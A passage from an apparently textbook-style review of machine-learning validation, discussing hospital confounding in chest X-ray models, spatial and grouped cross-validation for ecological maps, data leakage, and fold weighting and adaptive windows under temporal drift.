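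A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out patients from the two combined, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and only 20% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any of them, gives an AUROC of 0.861. This ranking cannot separate images from the same hospital, and the network's AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

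Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

To test whether the pneumonia networks used this information, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed.

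| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the disease, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict it. It is less certain that this also made them worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. With the full data, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the two networks trained on a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Pooling the hospitals may well have improved the model even though it inflated the validation score.

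Records can also share a source that nobody thought to label as one. A neural network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with inverted colours.

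### Forest maps and distance

In map data, records are related when they come from the same neighbourhood. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to calculate forest biomass in one-kilometre squares. They then predicted biomass from 36 satellite, climate, terrain and soil variables using a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

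With ten random folds, the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass ($R^2$) was 0.53. It fell to 0.14 when the squares were divided into 44 geographical clusters and one cluster was held out at a time. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, not much better than the 82 from predicting the training average everywhere.

They also tested one square at a time, removing all training squares within a chosen distance of it. $R^2$ was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was about 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. They discarded test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so the decline was not simply due to unfamiliar climates or terrain.

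A model that used only the longitude and latitude of each square did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues also predicted the coordinates from the 36 variables and were typically off by about 25 km. Rainfall, temperature, terrain and the other variables together thus indicated roughly where a square was, so the model could predict its biomass from that of nearby squares. That is useful for filling small gaps between sampled squares, but of little use for forests far from any of them.

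*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a similar gap for a global map of specific leaf area, which is a plant's leaf area relative to its leaf mass. The map's $R^2$ was 0.62 with random folds and 0.30 with spatial folds.

### Leakage across scientific fields

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reran studies that predict civil wars, where researchers believed that complex models were far better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

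An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), describes its count as a lower bound, partly because fields use different terms for the same errors, which makes the errors hard to search for. The count also gives no rate, because the reviews looked for faulty papers in their own fields. Nobody knows what share of all ML-based science papers has the problem.

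Related records explain only some of these cases. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* lists duplicate records among them, along with selecting features on the training and test data together, which better grouping does not fix. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 60 random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. Choosing the best features with all 60 labels and then cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while choosing them again within each training set gives 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve.

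### Keeping related records together

Blocked cross-validation keeps related cases in the same fold. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues reviewed such designs in 2017 for data with structure in time, in space, in groups or in evolutionary descent. For groups such as patients, the procedure is:

1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use, for example the patient, and label every record with its group.
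2. Assign whole groups to folds. Balance the class frequencies as far as possible without splitting a group.
3. For each fold, carry out every step that learns from data on the other folds only. This includes scaling the inputs and choosing features. If tuning uses inner folds, they must keep groups together too, or it will favour models that recognise patients.
4. Score the model on the groups held out.

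Grouped CV with as many folds as groups is called leave-one-group-out CV, or leave-one-site-out CV when the groups are hospitals or other locations. The groups can also be types of event. In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) choose models to detect faults in power networks and buildings by holding out one known fault type at a time. They do this because the next fault may be of a type nobody has recorded.

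Analysts must also decide how much each group counts. Let $I_s$ be the $n_s$ records of group $s$, and $f_{-s}$ a model fitted without them. The average over records and the average over groups are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{G}\sum_{i\in I_s}\ell\big(y_i, f_{-s}(x_i)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{s=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\in I_s}\ell\big(y_i, f_{-s}(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on one patient's 90 records and 30% on the records of nine other patients, who have ten each. The average error rate is 20% over records and 28% over patients. A hospital needs the average over records to estimate how many of the model's predictions will be wrong, provided future patients contribute records in the same uneven way. To estimate how well the model serves a typical patient, it needs the average over patients.

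Locations have no natural groups, so the analyst has to create them, usually with the help of a variogram. A variogram plots how much the values at two points differ against the distance between the points. The curve rises and then levels off at the distance beyond which the values are no longer correlated, which is about 120 km for the biomass in central Africa. The analyst forms blocks larger than this distance and holds out each one in turn. Ploton and colleagues allowed up to 150 km between squares in the same cluster.

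Squares near the edge of a block still have close neighbours in the next one. Removing all training points within a chosen radius of the test point avoids this problem, and trying several radii shows how the error grows with distance. Ploton and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.14 with clusters but nearly zero with radii beyond 100 km. They suspected that their clusters were too small, partly because of these close neighbours across edges. The radius method requires many more model fits, and they needed 16,000 for 1,000 test squares and 16 radii.

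### The price of having few sites

Grouped folds often need no more computation than random ones. Their main disadvantage is that the uncertainty of the estimate depends on the number of groups, which may be very small. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, three medical centres contribute 200 examinations each, and their machines affect the measurements differently. Random folds that mix the centres give an accuracy of 93.0%. Holding out one centre at a time gives 89.0%, 80.0% and 61.0%, or 76.7% overall.

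The three results have a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A conventional 95% interval for the average accuracy at new centres would be

$$76.7 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{14.3}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 76.7 \pm 35.5,$$

or 41% to 112%. The upper end is impossible, and the interval also assumes that the three centres are a random sample of all centres, which they rarely are. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the individual results instead. With the same spread, an analyst would need more than 30 centres for a margin of five points. More examinations at the three centres would barely narrow the interval, since 200 examinations already determine each centre's accuracy to within a few points.

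The scores are also biased because each tested model was trained on data from two centres, while the deployed model will be trained on data from three. The third centre adds another kind of machine as well as more cases, so the deployed model may perform better at a new centre than these scores suggest. With 30 centres, leaving one out would make little difference.

Even so, these rough results are more useful for predicting performance at a fourth centre than the precise 93.0%, which no held-out centre reached. They also show that something at the third centre needs investigation.

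### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Random folds can make forest maps look more accurate than they are, but Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial folds make maps look less accurate than they are. A map's accuracy is an average over all its pixels, including the many that lie close to a sampled point, but spatial CV tests the model only far from its training data, where predictions tend to be worse.

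Suppose a land cover map is wrong for 5% of pixels near a sampled point and 30% of pixels far from one, and 80% of its pixels are near. Its true error rate is

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%.$$

If the samples lie in tight clusters, random folds test only predictions near other samples and give an error of 5%, while large blocks test only predictions far from the training data and give 30%. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for regions A and B, with distance from the training data in place of region.

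Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring test locations picked at random from the whole map. The average error at these locations is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, however similar neighbouring pixels are. Test locations next to training locations don't bias the estimate, because on average the sample contains the same proportion of them as the map does. Ploton and colleagues had written that random cross-validation is "inherently invalid in a geospatial context" because neighbours are correlated. Wadoux and colleagues' argument implies that correlation alone does no harm if the test points represent the map.

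To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 km, and treated it as the truth. They sampled 500 pixels, fitted a random forest, and compared each method's estimate with the model's actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs. Random CV was nearly unbiased when the samples were on a regular grid or scattered at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error under every design, and their bias was larger than random CV's even with clustered samples.

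How pessimistic the estimate is depends on the distance chosen. Wadoux and colleagues followed the usual advice and used 350 km, slightly more than the range of correlation in their data. A shorter distance would have given a lower error estimate but would not have ensured independence. They see no way to achieve both, and conclude that neither random CV with clustered data nor spatial CV is suitable for judging a map.

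The central African data came from logging concessions, in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them. Wadoux and colleagues also found random CV too optimistic for data clustered like this, so their result does not support the 0.53. The 0.14 is not the map's accuracy either, because that depends on how much of the forest lies close to a sampled square. Ploton and colleagues mapped the expected $R^2$ based on the distance to the nearest sample, which is more useful than either number.

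One reply to Wadoux and colleagues is that researchers often cannot get data from random test locations. Some locations are hard to reach, and many studies rely on data that others collected for other purposes. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* describes this difficulty even for a well-studied continent, where countries measure their forests in different ways and mostly restrict access to the data. There were no reference measurements for biomass below the ground. Wadoux and colleagues point to global maps that others have checked with random samples, so random sampling is possible in principle, and the obstacle is often money and access.

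de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, a group that includes all four authors of the 2021 paper, looked for ways to use clustered samples. They tried giving less weight to densely sampled places, and modelling the spatial pattern of the errors. Neither worked in every situation.

Linnenbrink and colleagues calculate the distance from each pixel on the map to the nearest sample, and from each held-out sample to the nearest sample in the other folds. They propose choosing folds that make these two sets of distances as similar as possible. This produces nearly random folds if the samples are scattered over the whole map, and something closer to blocks if they are clustered.

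Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with this method and added two designs, one with some areas left unsampled and one in which the model had to predict a new region. The matched folds gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region, where all forms of CV, including blocks, were too optimistic because the region had conditions that no fold contained. They would restrict both the map and its accuracy estimate to places where the predictor variables are about as close to the training data as they were in validation. This brought the estimate closer to the true error but left parts of the map blank.

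Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, also found that random and spatial CV can be badly biased when samples are clustered or overrepresent certain conditions. They propose testing one sample at a time, removing the training samples within a radius around it that varies from test to test, then weighting the errors so that distances and environmental conditions match those across the map. In their study of nitrogen dioxide across Germany, ordinary CV seemed to overestimate the error because the monitoring stations were not representative of the country. Uneven sampling can therefore make a score too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, although the map's true error is unknown.

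The two sides now agree on most of the facts. Random folds work well for scattered samples but underestimate error for clustered ones, while large blocks overestimate it for any map that covers only places near its samples. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a cross-validation estimate is good enough when nobody can collect test data at random locations.

### Should near neighbours be together or apart?

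DOB-SCV, the balancing method described in the previous section, puts similar cases in different folds so that the training and validation data are alike, whereas blocking puts them in the same fold so that the model cannot benefit from the resemblance. The choice between them depends on how close the nearest training case will be to each new case when the model is in use.

Two unrelated loan applicants may have similar incomes by coincidence. Training a model on one and testing it on the other is realistic, because a new applicant will also resemble some people in the training data. Two scans from one patient are similar because they come from the same person. Training on one and testing on the other is unrealistic, because the training data will contain no other scan from a new patient. If a data set contains both kinds of similarity, the analyst can keep each patient's scans in one fold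 and then spread similar patients across the folds.

| Intended use | How to form the folds |
|---|---|
| The second eye of a patient whose first eye is in the training data | Eyes of one patient may be in different folds |
| New patients at the same hospitals | Keep each patient's records together |
| New hospitals | Keep each hospital's records together |
| A map of an area with samples scattered throughout | Random folds |
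| A map with clustered samples and large gaps | Match the distances between the map and its samples |
| A region without samples | Hold out whole regions |

If a model will predict later records of the same patients, the folds also have to respect the order in time.

The 93.0% in the three-centre example is therefore a fair estimate for new examinations at those three centres, as long as each examination comes from a different patient and nothing else changes. Many models will serve both old and new sites. Baygin and colleagues advise against averaging the two results, and a simple average would indeed describe no real use. But if the developer expects four fifths of examinations to come from the existing centres and one fifth from new ones, weights based on those shares give a meaningful overall accuracy:

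$$0.8 \times 93.0\% + 0.2 \times 76.7\% \approx 89.7\%.$$

The lower figure would still apply to patients at a new centre, but it is based on only three centres and could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

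## Validation when the data change over time

A model that forecasts sales or detects fraud always works on cases newer than its training data. The order of the cases matters little unless the data change over time. When they do, a validation score depends on which periods the training and test cases come from and how much weight each test receives.

### How random folds let a model train on the future

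Random cross-validation spreads each month's cases across all the folds. A model tested on cases from March has therefore trained on other cases from March and on later ones, which it would not have had when predicting those cases in actual use.

Let $y_t$ be a price that moves each month by an independent random step $e_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If a fold holds out one month and leaves both neighbouring months in the training data, the best guess is the average of the neighbours. Its error is

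$$y_t - \tfrac12(y_{t-1}+y_{t+1}) = \tfrac12(e_t - e_{t+1}),$$

which has variance $\sigma^2/2$. A real forecast for next month can use only the current price, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2$. For a forecast a year ahead it is $12\sigma^2$, or 24 times the validation figure.

The gap in real data is usually much smaller, and it varies. *Aeolus* (2025), a data set of flight delays, includes a comparison of seven models under both kinds of split. The AUROC was on average 0.057 higher with random splits than with splits by time. For a plain neural network, it was 0.645 with a random split and 0.600 with a split by time. The network's accuracy was nearly the same under both (68.8% and 68.9%), so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

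*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests three models that predict whether users will click. At one start date, a random split gave an AUROC about 0.014 higher than a test on the nearest future day. At another date, the difference was below 0.001. But for logistic regression, the calibration error (the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) looked about half as large with a random split as with the future-day test at both dates.

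### Testing on the period that follows

Forward validation, also called walk-forward or rolling-origin validation, trains a model only on past data and tests it on the data that come next. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) describes its two main forms.

With an expanding window:

1. Train on the first $h$ periods.
2. Test on the $m$ periods that follow.
3. Move the end of the training window forward, keep its start where it is, and repeat until the data run out.

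A sliding window works the same way, except that the start moves forward too, so every model trains on $h$ periods. Last-period validation runs only the final test. With ten years of data, $h=3$ and $m=1$, the schemes look like this:

| Scheme | First test | Second test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | Train 2016–2018, test 2019 | Train 2016–2019, test 2020 | Train 2016–2024, test 2025 |
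| Sliding window | Train 2016–2018, test 2019 | Train 2017–2019, test 2020 | Train 2022–2024, test 2025 |
| Last period | None | None | Train on either window above, test 2025 |

The analyst then refits the chosen model on data up to the end of 2025.

An expanding window uses all the history, but its early models train on little data, so their scores may understate how well the final model will perform. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting each fold's score against the size of its training set instead of a single average. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), which studies ships, keeps the ratio of training to validation data at 80:20 in every fold to make the folds more comparable. A sliding window avoids the problem of small early training sets because every fold uses as many periods for training as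 the deployed model will.

Some labels are known only after a delay. If the label is whether a borrower defaults within 12 months, nobody knows it for a loan made in December 2018 until December 2019. A model trained at the start of 2019 could not have used that label, so the folds need a gap between the training and test periods. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* recommends a gap equal to the label's delay plus two to three times the period over which the data stay correlated. If that period is two months, the gap for the loans is 16 to 18 months.

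Data split by time may also need the grouping described in the previous section. A retailer may train one model on the sales of many products, where each product's sales form one series, and later use it for new products. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes procedures that hold out whole series as well as later periods. Splitting by time alone gave overoptimistic estimates more often than several of these procedures did.

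Forward validation stops a model from training on data from after the test period, but all the test data still come from the past. Suppose the error in the table's tests rose by one percentage point a year, from 8% in 2019 to 14% in 2025. The average over the seven tests is 11%, while the error in 2026 will be about 15% if the trend continues. The last test's error of 14% is closer but is based on only one year of test data.

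### When ordinary k-fold cross-validation remains valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, identified an important case in which random folds are acceptable. An autoregressive model predicts a series from its own recent values:

$$y_t = f(y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Bergmeir and colleagues show that standard k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models whose errors $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated. The errors are uncorrelated, for example, when a model includes all the past values that matter, even if it also includes some that don't. To apply the method, the analyst turns the series into a table in which each row has $p$ past values as inputs and the next value as the label, then splits the rows at random.

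The inputs then contain all the information that past data hold about $y_t$, and the errors in other rows do not help to predict the remainder. In the price example, the validation error was misleadingly low because the model used the following month's price. A model limited to the previous month's price would have an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2$ in both validation and use.

If a model omits a past value that matters, its errors in neighbouring rows are correlated, and a flexible model can learn some of a held-out row's error from the rows around it. Analysts can check for this by testing whether the model's errors are correlated over time. The result also requires the series to be stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change, so it covers dependence between cases but not drift.

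Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that some bias remains even under these conditions. Let $\mu_t$ be the true expected value of $y_t$ given the past, and $\tilde\mu_t$ the prediction of a model fitted without row $t$. The squared error on that row is

$$(y_t-\tilde\mu_t)^2 = \varepsilon_t^2 + 2\varepsilon_t(\mu_t-\tilde\mu_t) + (\mu_t-\tilde\mu_t)^2.$$

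CV ranks models correctly on average if the middle term averages zero, as it does for independent data. In a time series, however, $y_t$ is also an input in the next row. The error $\varepsilon_t$ therefore influences the fitted model even when row $t$ is left out, and the middle term can have a nonzero mean. This bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one CV selects. It disappears as the series gets longer. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but does not measure it, so the result justifies caution with short series but does not show that CV usually fails on them.

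### What drift does to the choice of model

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) drops the requirement that the series be stationary. Baranovski examines how much worse a model chosen by sliding-window validation can perform in deployment than the best available model, and how this gap depends on the weight of each fold.

The data arrive in periods $1,\dots,T$, and the cases are independent of one another, but each period $t$ has its own distribution $P_t$. Baranovski assumes that distributions cannot differ by more than an amount that grows with the time between them:

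$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t, P_{t'}) \le L\,|t-t'|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With $L = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 1$, distributions 5 months apart have a total variation distance of at most 0.1, while distributions 50 months apart may not overlap at all.

A configuration is everything the analyst fixes before fitting, such as the type of model and its settings. Let $\mathcal R(\lambda)$ be the deployment risk of the best model that configuration $\lambda$ could produce with unlimited data from the final training window. If validation selects $\hat\lambda$ and the best configuration is $\lambda^*$, the excess deployment risk is $\mathcal R(\hat\lambda)-\mathcal R(\lambda^*)$. This difference measures the error from choosing the wrong configuration and excludes the deployed model's error from fitting to limited data, which arises with any configuration.

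Because $\hat\lambda$ has the lowest validation score, its excess risk is at most the amount by which the score underestimates the risk of $\hat\lambda$, plus the amount by which it overestimates the risk of $\lambda^*$. Baranovski bounds both amounts. For $K$ folds with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, and a loss between 0 and $M$, with high probability

$$\mathcal R(\hat\lambda)-\mathcal R(\lambda^*) \le \sum_k w_k \min\big(M,\, M(q+u_k)\big) + \sum_k w_k \min\big(M,\, M(b_k+r_k)+e_k\big) + \frac{cM}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

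- **Drift.** The terms $q$, $u_k$, $b_k$ and $r_k$ limit how far apart two sets of periods can be. They compare deployment with the final training window ($q$), the fold's test periods with that window ($u_k$), the fold's test periods with its own training window ($b_k$), and the fold's training window with deployment ($r_k$).
- **Estimation.** The term $e_k$ allows for the fold's model having learned from limited data. It shrinks as the fold's training set grows.
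- **Noise.** The last term allows for chance in the test scores. $N$ is the smallest number of test cases in any fold, and $c$ depends on the number of configurations, the number of test periods per fold and the confidence level.

With equal weights, the oldest folds count as much as the newest. If $L = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 1$ again, and each fold has five training periods and one test period, a record of 100 periods gives 95 folds. Of these, 41 (43%) are so old that their drift terms reach the cap $M$. With 500 periods, the share is 441 of 495, or 89%. The bound is then no lower than $M$, which the excess risk can never exceed anyway. This alone doesn't prove that equal weights lead to bad choices, since the true excess risk may be far below its bound.

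Giving more weight to recent folds shrinks the drift terms but increases the noise. Baranovski studies weights that are multiplied by a constant factor $\rho$ for each period of a fold's age. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives equal weights, and $\rho = 0$ uses only the last fold. A half-life rule sets $\rho$ between these values, at $2^{-1/h}$, so that a fold's weight halves every $h$ periods.

The quantity $1/\sum_k w_k^2$ is an effective number of folds. On a long record it is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, or about 14 for a half-life of five periods. Using only the last fold therefore makes the noise term about 3.8 times as large as under the half-life rule. More cases per period reduce the noise but not the drift, so with larger samples, minimising the bound puts more weight on recent folds.

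### A simulation, wages and flight delays

Baranovski's simulation has four candidate models, each a regression on a different feature, and only ten cases per period. Over time, the most useful feature changes from the first to the fourth, which has been best for the last ten periods. On a long record, validation with equal weights selects the first feature, the worst choice for deployment. By the simulation's formula, this adds about 0.33 to the expected squared error. Weights with $\rho = 0.8$ perform about the same whatever the record's length.

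The excess risk from using only the last fold also doesn't depend on the length of the record, but it is about three times as high as with $\rho = 0.8$, because the wrong feature often does better on just ten test cases. With only ten periods of data, it is higher than with equal weights (0.066 against 0.023).

The first application uses American survey data on the hourly wages of full-time workers from 1975 to 2025. Each candidate model predicts the logarithm of the wage from one characteristic: education, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, or marital status. Sex was the best predictor through 1982 and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers per year, validation with equal weights did not switch from sex to education until 1990, and the half-life rule did not switch until 1988. Using the last fold alone mostly failed only for deployment in 1983, when the latest test year was 1982.

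Smaller samples reverse the result. The table gives the average excess risk for deployment from 1986 to 2025, multiplied by 1,000:

| Workers per year | Last fold only | Half-life of five years | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On the same scale, the total error is about 280, so even the worst of these choices costs only about 4%.

The second application predicts how late US flights arrive, using monthly data from 2010 to 2025. Each candidate model uses one characteristic, either departure hour, carrier, origin, destination or day of the week. Departure hour was best in 137 of 186 deployment months. In the other 49, another characteristic led by a small margin, usually for only a month or two. With 2,000 flights per month, weighting the folds equally selected departure hour every time. Using only the last fold selected whichever characteristic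 had led in the latest month, and did worse than equal weights in every calendar month from December to June. It did better only in September and October, because departure hour loses its large lead after the summer.

With 250 or more flights per month, weighting the folds equally worked best and using only the last fold worked worst. With 100 or fewer, all the weightings did much worse, because each fold had too few flights to fit the models with many groups, such as those with a separate group for each departure hour.

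The last fold's loss relative to equal weights falls from 5.6 squared minutes with 250 flights per month to 1.1 with 2,000 and 0.35 with all flights, so noise seems to cause most of the loss at 250 flights. Baranovski attributes the loss to a misleading newest month rather than to noise, because some loss remains when the folds use every flight.

It makes sense to give recent folds more weight when a change in which model is best lasts, and each period has enough cases to reveal it. If the changes are brief, the newest fold is a poor guide to future performance even with unlimited data, and if the samples are small, its score is mostly chance. An analyst can look for a lasting change by recording which model scores best on each fold. If one model is best for a long run of folds and then another is, the change is probably lasting, while frequent alternation suggests brief changes or noise.

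The half-life rule was never the worst of the three in either application, so it is a sensible default when nobody knows how the data drift. But with 250 flights per month, its excess risk was 2.4 times that of the best $\rho$ in hindsight.

Age is also the wrong basis for weights when old conditions return. For example, last December's data may be more useful than November's for a model that will be used in December. Baranovski weighted the flight folds by calendar month, but this did no better than equal weights. When a characteristic other than departure hour was best in one month, it was best again a year later only 12% of the time.

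These applications test the direction of the bound but not its size, because its noise terms alone were about 200 times the observed excess risk. The candidate models are also unusually simple, and the ranking of more complex models may change more or less often.

### Letting the data choose the window

A fixed half-life requires a guess about how fast the data change. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) instead use the data to choose how far back to look in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They hold out some cases from every period and average a model's loss on these cases over the last $k$ periods. A longer window reduces noise but may include outdated cases.

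For each window they compute a margin of error $\hat\psi_k$ for the average loss $\hat\mu_k$. They then estimate the harm from outdated cases by comparing the window with every shorter one:

$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i\le k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\Big)_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A disagreement larger than the two margins together is unlikely to be chance, so the method attributes the excess to drift. It selects the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$. In this made-up example, that is four months:

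| Window | Average error | Margin | Estimated harm from old cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 6 points | 0 | 6 |
| 4 months | 11% | 3 points | 0 | 3 |
| 16 months | 4% | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 4 |

The 16-month and four-month averages differ by 7 points, which exceeds their margins by 2.5 points. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate's error is, up to a logarithmic factor, no larger than their error bound for the best window in hindsight.

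The same method can choose between two models when it is applied to the difference between their losses. This can allow a longer window of past data. If a recession makes house prices harder to predict and raises both models' errors equally, old cases give the wrong error for each model but the right difference between them. With more than two candidates, the method runs a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons.

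Han and colleagues tested the adaptive window on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, using it to choose among ten candidate models for predicting the logarithm of the price. Its mean squared error was 0.071. Fixed validation windows of 1, 4 and 16 months gave 0.071, 0.069 and 0.071, while windows of 64 and 256 months gave 0.091 and 0.095. Long windows were best on a second data set, the weekly share of machine learning preprints about deep learning, which changes slowly. The adaptive window's excess error was 0.0024, compared with 0.0017 for a 64-week window and 0.0067 for a one-week window. The adaptive window did not beat the best fixed window on either data set, but it had lower error than the poorly performing ones and did not require knowing in advance which those were.

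An adaptive window and decaying fold weights are two ways to handle the same trade-off. The window ignores data older than its limit, while decaying weights give every fold some influence. The window's limit depends on the data, whereas Baranovski's theorem covers only weights fixed beforehand. Baranovski does not test the two methods against each other.

### Choosing the model and its training window together

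Drift also affects how much history a model should be trained on, and the right amount depends on the model. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds a fitted model's excess error by three terms: how badly its family of models fits current conditions, how uncertain the fit is, and the largest total variation distance between the present and any period in the training window. A more flexible family reduces the first term but needs more data to control the second. Getting that data means including older cases, which can increase the third.

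They illustrate this with a label that follows a straight line plus a small wave. The slope of the line changes by $\eta$ each period, the wave has height $\gamma$, and each period supplies one case. Ignoring constants, the best training window is $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for a linear model and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for a flexible one, and the error bounds are $\gamma^2+\eta^{1/2}$ and $\eta^{2/5}$. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the windows are 100 and about 250 periods, and the bounds are 0.020 and 0.025. The linear model has the lower bound even though it cannot represent the wave. If the drift were slow enough, the flexible model would have the lower bound.

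Their selection method treats every combination of model family, settings and training window as a candidate. It compares candidates in pairs, choosing a separate validation window for each pair as Han and colleagues do. They used it to predict the returns of 17 American industry portfolios. The table shows the $R^2$ relative to a forecast of zero, averaged over industries:

| How the model was selected | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
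|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive validation window | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Validation on all history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Validation on the last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Five-fold CV on the last 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

The adaptive method did best in every column. Its lead over using all history was small except in the 1990 recession, and the evaluation covers only five months of that recession. The 32-month window did worst over the whole period. Returns are so noisy that discarding old validation data did more harm than good, even in markets that change. This fits Baranovski's results for small samples.

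### Do time-based splits change which method wins?

Researchers usually compare general methods for tabular data on random splits. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 data sets from existing benchmarks and found 53 that might drift over time, but only 15 with the timestamps needed to split them by date. It introduced eight industrial data sets with timestamps, covering problems such as loan defaults, insurance offers and delivery times.

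Rubachev and colleagues compared four methods on three splits by time and three random splits, with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. The methods ranked differently on the two kinds of split. On most of the data sets, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test cases came from a later period. The researchers suggest that tree methods may be less robust to shift, or may benefit more from the time-based leakage in random splits.

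In their larger comparison, which used only time-based splits, tree methods and simple neural networks with a special encoding of numerical inputs did best. Methods that predict by looking up similar training cases had outperformed tree methods on older benchmarks, but here they ranked below even a plain neural network. Drift is a plausible reason, since old cases may no longer be useful examples. But the new data sets also have many more features than the older benchmarks, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of time.

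In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that the ranking depended partly on how Rubachev and colleagues had chosen their validation data. Cai and Ye kept the later test period but randomly split the earlier data into training and validation sets. Average performance on the test period improved by 2.17%, the look-up methods gained the most, and the rankings moved back towards those on older benchmarks.

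Validating on data from just before the test period keeps the most recent cases out of training. In a controlled comparison of three methods, training on data right up to the test period improved performance by 1.62% on average. Making the gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test added 0.59%. Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the newest data and validating on older data. This performed as well as random validation and varied much less between runs.

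Cai and Ye could tell that random validation helped only because they tested every model on a later period, so their result does not justify random test sets. The benefit of random validation also depends on whether the analyst refits the chosen model, as Baranovski's procedure does. Refitting puts the newest cases back into training, but it is awkward if the analyst uses the validation set to decide when to stop training a neural network.

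The ranking of the leading methods still depends on how the validation data are chosen. In Cai and Ye's experiments, an ensemble of neural networks called TabM had the best average rank with random validation, while CatBoost, a tree method, ranked best with their own split. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) later reported a neural network that adjusts how it treats each feature over time and consistently outperforms tree methods on the same eight data sets.

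## When validation picks the wrong model

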